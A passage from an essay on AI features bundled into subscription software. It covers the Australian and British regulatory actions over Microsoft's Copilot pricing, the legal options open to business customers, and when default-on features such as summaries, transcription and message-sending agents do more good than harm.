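Regulators have begun to act on bundled AI, mainly over what suppliers told customers about prices. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over Copilot in its subscriptions for home use. The ACCC alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that Microsoft added Copilot, raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179, and told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could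 accept these changes or cancel.

Subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept the old features at the old price, without Copilot. They saw it only after going to their account page, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next screen. The ACCC argued in court that this "minimised the number of consumers opting out", as iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports. After the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*.

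Microsoft is nevertheless contesting the case, and Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (July 2026) describes its defence. Microsoft accepts that its two emails and its October 2024 blog post left out the Classic plan. But it calls the plan a "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, and points out that a January 2025 blog post did mention it. It also argues that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model", and that adding Copilot was therefore only the next step in a product that subscribers knew would change.

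Maddocks doubts that this will succeed, because it explains why Microsoft added Copilot but not why a message about people's choices left out a cheaper one. That seems right, but the argument about subscriptions still deserves attention, since any supplier could make it about any update. It is persuasive for a faster search or a better spelling checker, but less so when the supplier still sells the product without the change. The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote.

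In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on 27 July 2026 into whether Microsoft gave Personal and Family subscribers clear information before they renewed. It has not yet made a finding and has promised an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026).

### What a business customer could claim

Neither regulator's case covers business subscriptions, so the accounts office would not get a refund through either one, even if it had received the same emails about its own plan.

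A business might have a claim of its own. Australia's ban on misleading conduct protects businesses as well as consumers, so a Sydney firm could sue if it lost money because a supplier hid a cheaper plan. Small firms there can also challenge unfair terms in standard contracts. In Britain, the rules the CMA is applying protect people who buy for private purposes, so a London firm would have to rely on its contract or show that a false statement led it to agree. Few small firms would hire a lawyer over a price rise like Google's $2 per person a month.

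Such a claim also requires misleading conduct. A supplier that describes a feature accurately, gives the promised notice and then switches the feature on has not misled anybody, even if nobody read the notice. Consumer law therefore does little to stop suppliers from switching features on by default, and it helps business customers less than households.

Competition law does cover software sold to businesses, but its aim is to protect competition between suppliers. In September 2025 the European Commission made Microsoft's promise to sell its office programs without Teams, at a lower price, legally binding. The case began with a complaint from Slack, a rival chat program, and the Commission was concerned that bundling gave Teams an unfair advantage. In a similar case about an AI assistant, a competition authority would examine whether rival assistants could still compete. It would not check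 whether the invoice panel can read a credit note. The case could still leave customers with a cheaper plan without AI, which many would welcome.

### Four features, four answers

Since the law mostly leaves the choice to suppliers, it helps to ask when a default does more good than harm. Consider only the customers who never open the settings page, and suppose 80% of them would want a certain feature if they thought about it. Leaving it off costs those 80% the benefit. Switching it on costs the other 20% whatever harm it does them. Default-on comes out ahead as long as

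*harm to a customer who would refuse ÷ benefit to a customer who would accept < share who would accept ÷ share who would refuse*

If 80% of customers favour having AI on by default, the harm to each of the others can be up to four times the benefit to each customer in favour before total harm exceeds total benefit. If 95% favour it, the harm can be up to 19 times the benefit. A supplier that has never asked its customers doesn't know the share in favour, and it has a reason to guess high. The calculation also leaves out people who aren't customers, such as the bakery whose bills the accounts office pays.

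| On by default | If it goes wrong | What switching it off leaves behind | Who can tell that AI is at work | People outside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting button | A poor draft, which the clerk can discard | Almost nothing | The clerk, who pressed the button | Affected only if she sends the draft |
| Automatic email summaries | A clerk misses a client's instruction | The missed instruction, and the habit of not reading | The clerk, if there is a label | The client who wrote the email |
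| Transcription that starts with every meeting | A private remark becomes a searchable record | Transcripts, and copies that people have shared | Everyone present, if the software announces it | Guests, who had no say in the settings |
| Agent that sends messages | A client receives a wrong promise or somebody else's file | Everything it has sent | Perhaps only the clerk | Everyone who gets a message |

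Switching on a drafting button by default is easy to defend, even if only half of the customers would have chosen it, because it does almost no harm to a firm that doesn't want it. The default stops being defensible if people open the tool by accident with the space bar, or if the software sends the text to the supplier before anyone has pressed the button. Beignon and colleagues would presumably object that even a modest button creates demand for AI that didn't exist before.

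Automatic summaries are the hardest case. A hurried clerk also misses things when skimming long emails, and a good model may well miss fewer. A blind colleague who listens to her email might save an hour a day. But the clerk can't see what a summary left out, and the client who wrote the email never learns that the clerk read only a two-line summary. A supplier could keep most of the benefit by providing a button that opens the summary instead of showing it automatically. That seems the better default for now. Someone who has tested the summaries and found them more reliable than hurried human reading could reasonably disagree, and would have a stronger case with each new model.

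Transcription should not start automatically when a meeting includes people from outside the office. The accounts office's clients talk about debts and divorces in these meetings, and they did not agree to the office's settings. The office may also break the law, since Germany makes it a crime to record a private conversation without permission and California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential one. A deaf colleague may depend on seeing the words, but live captions that disappear afterwards would meet that need without creating a record. People disagree more about internal meetings. An employer could fairly decide to transcribe every weekly planning meeting, provided everyone knows, but it is harder to see why the supplier should decide this for the employer.

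An agent that sends messages meets none of these criteria. The office can't recall an email once a client has read it, and the client may think the clerk wrote it. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about one wrong message a week in an office that sends 200 a day. Microsoft itself released Cowork switched off, though perhaps because it costs extra.

People disagree about whether agents that wait for approval should be on by default. If the agent writes a message and a clerk has to press "send", it looks much like a drafting button, and a supplier could argue for the same default. That argument holds only while the clerk reads each message. Once she presses "send" without reading, the agent is in effect sending messages by itself, even if it is set to require approval.
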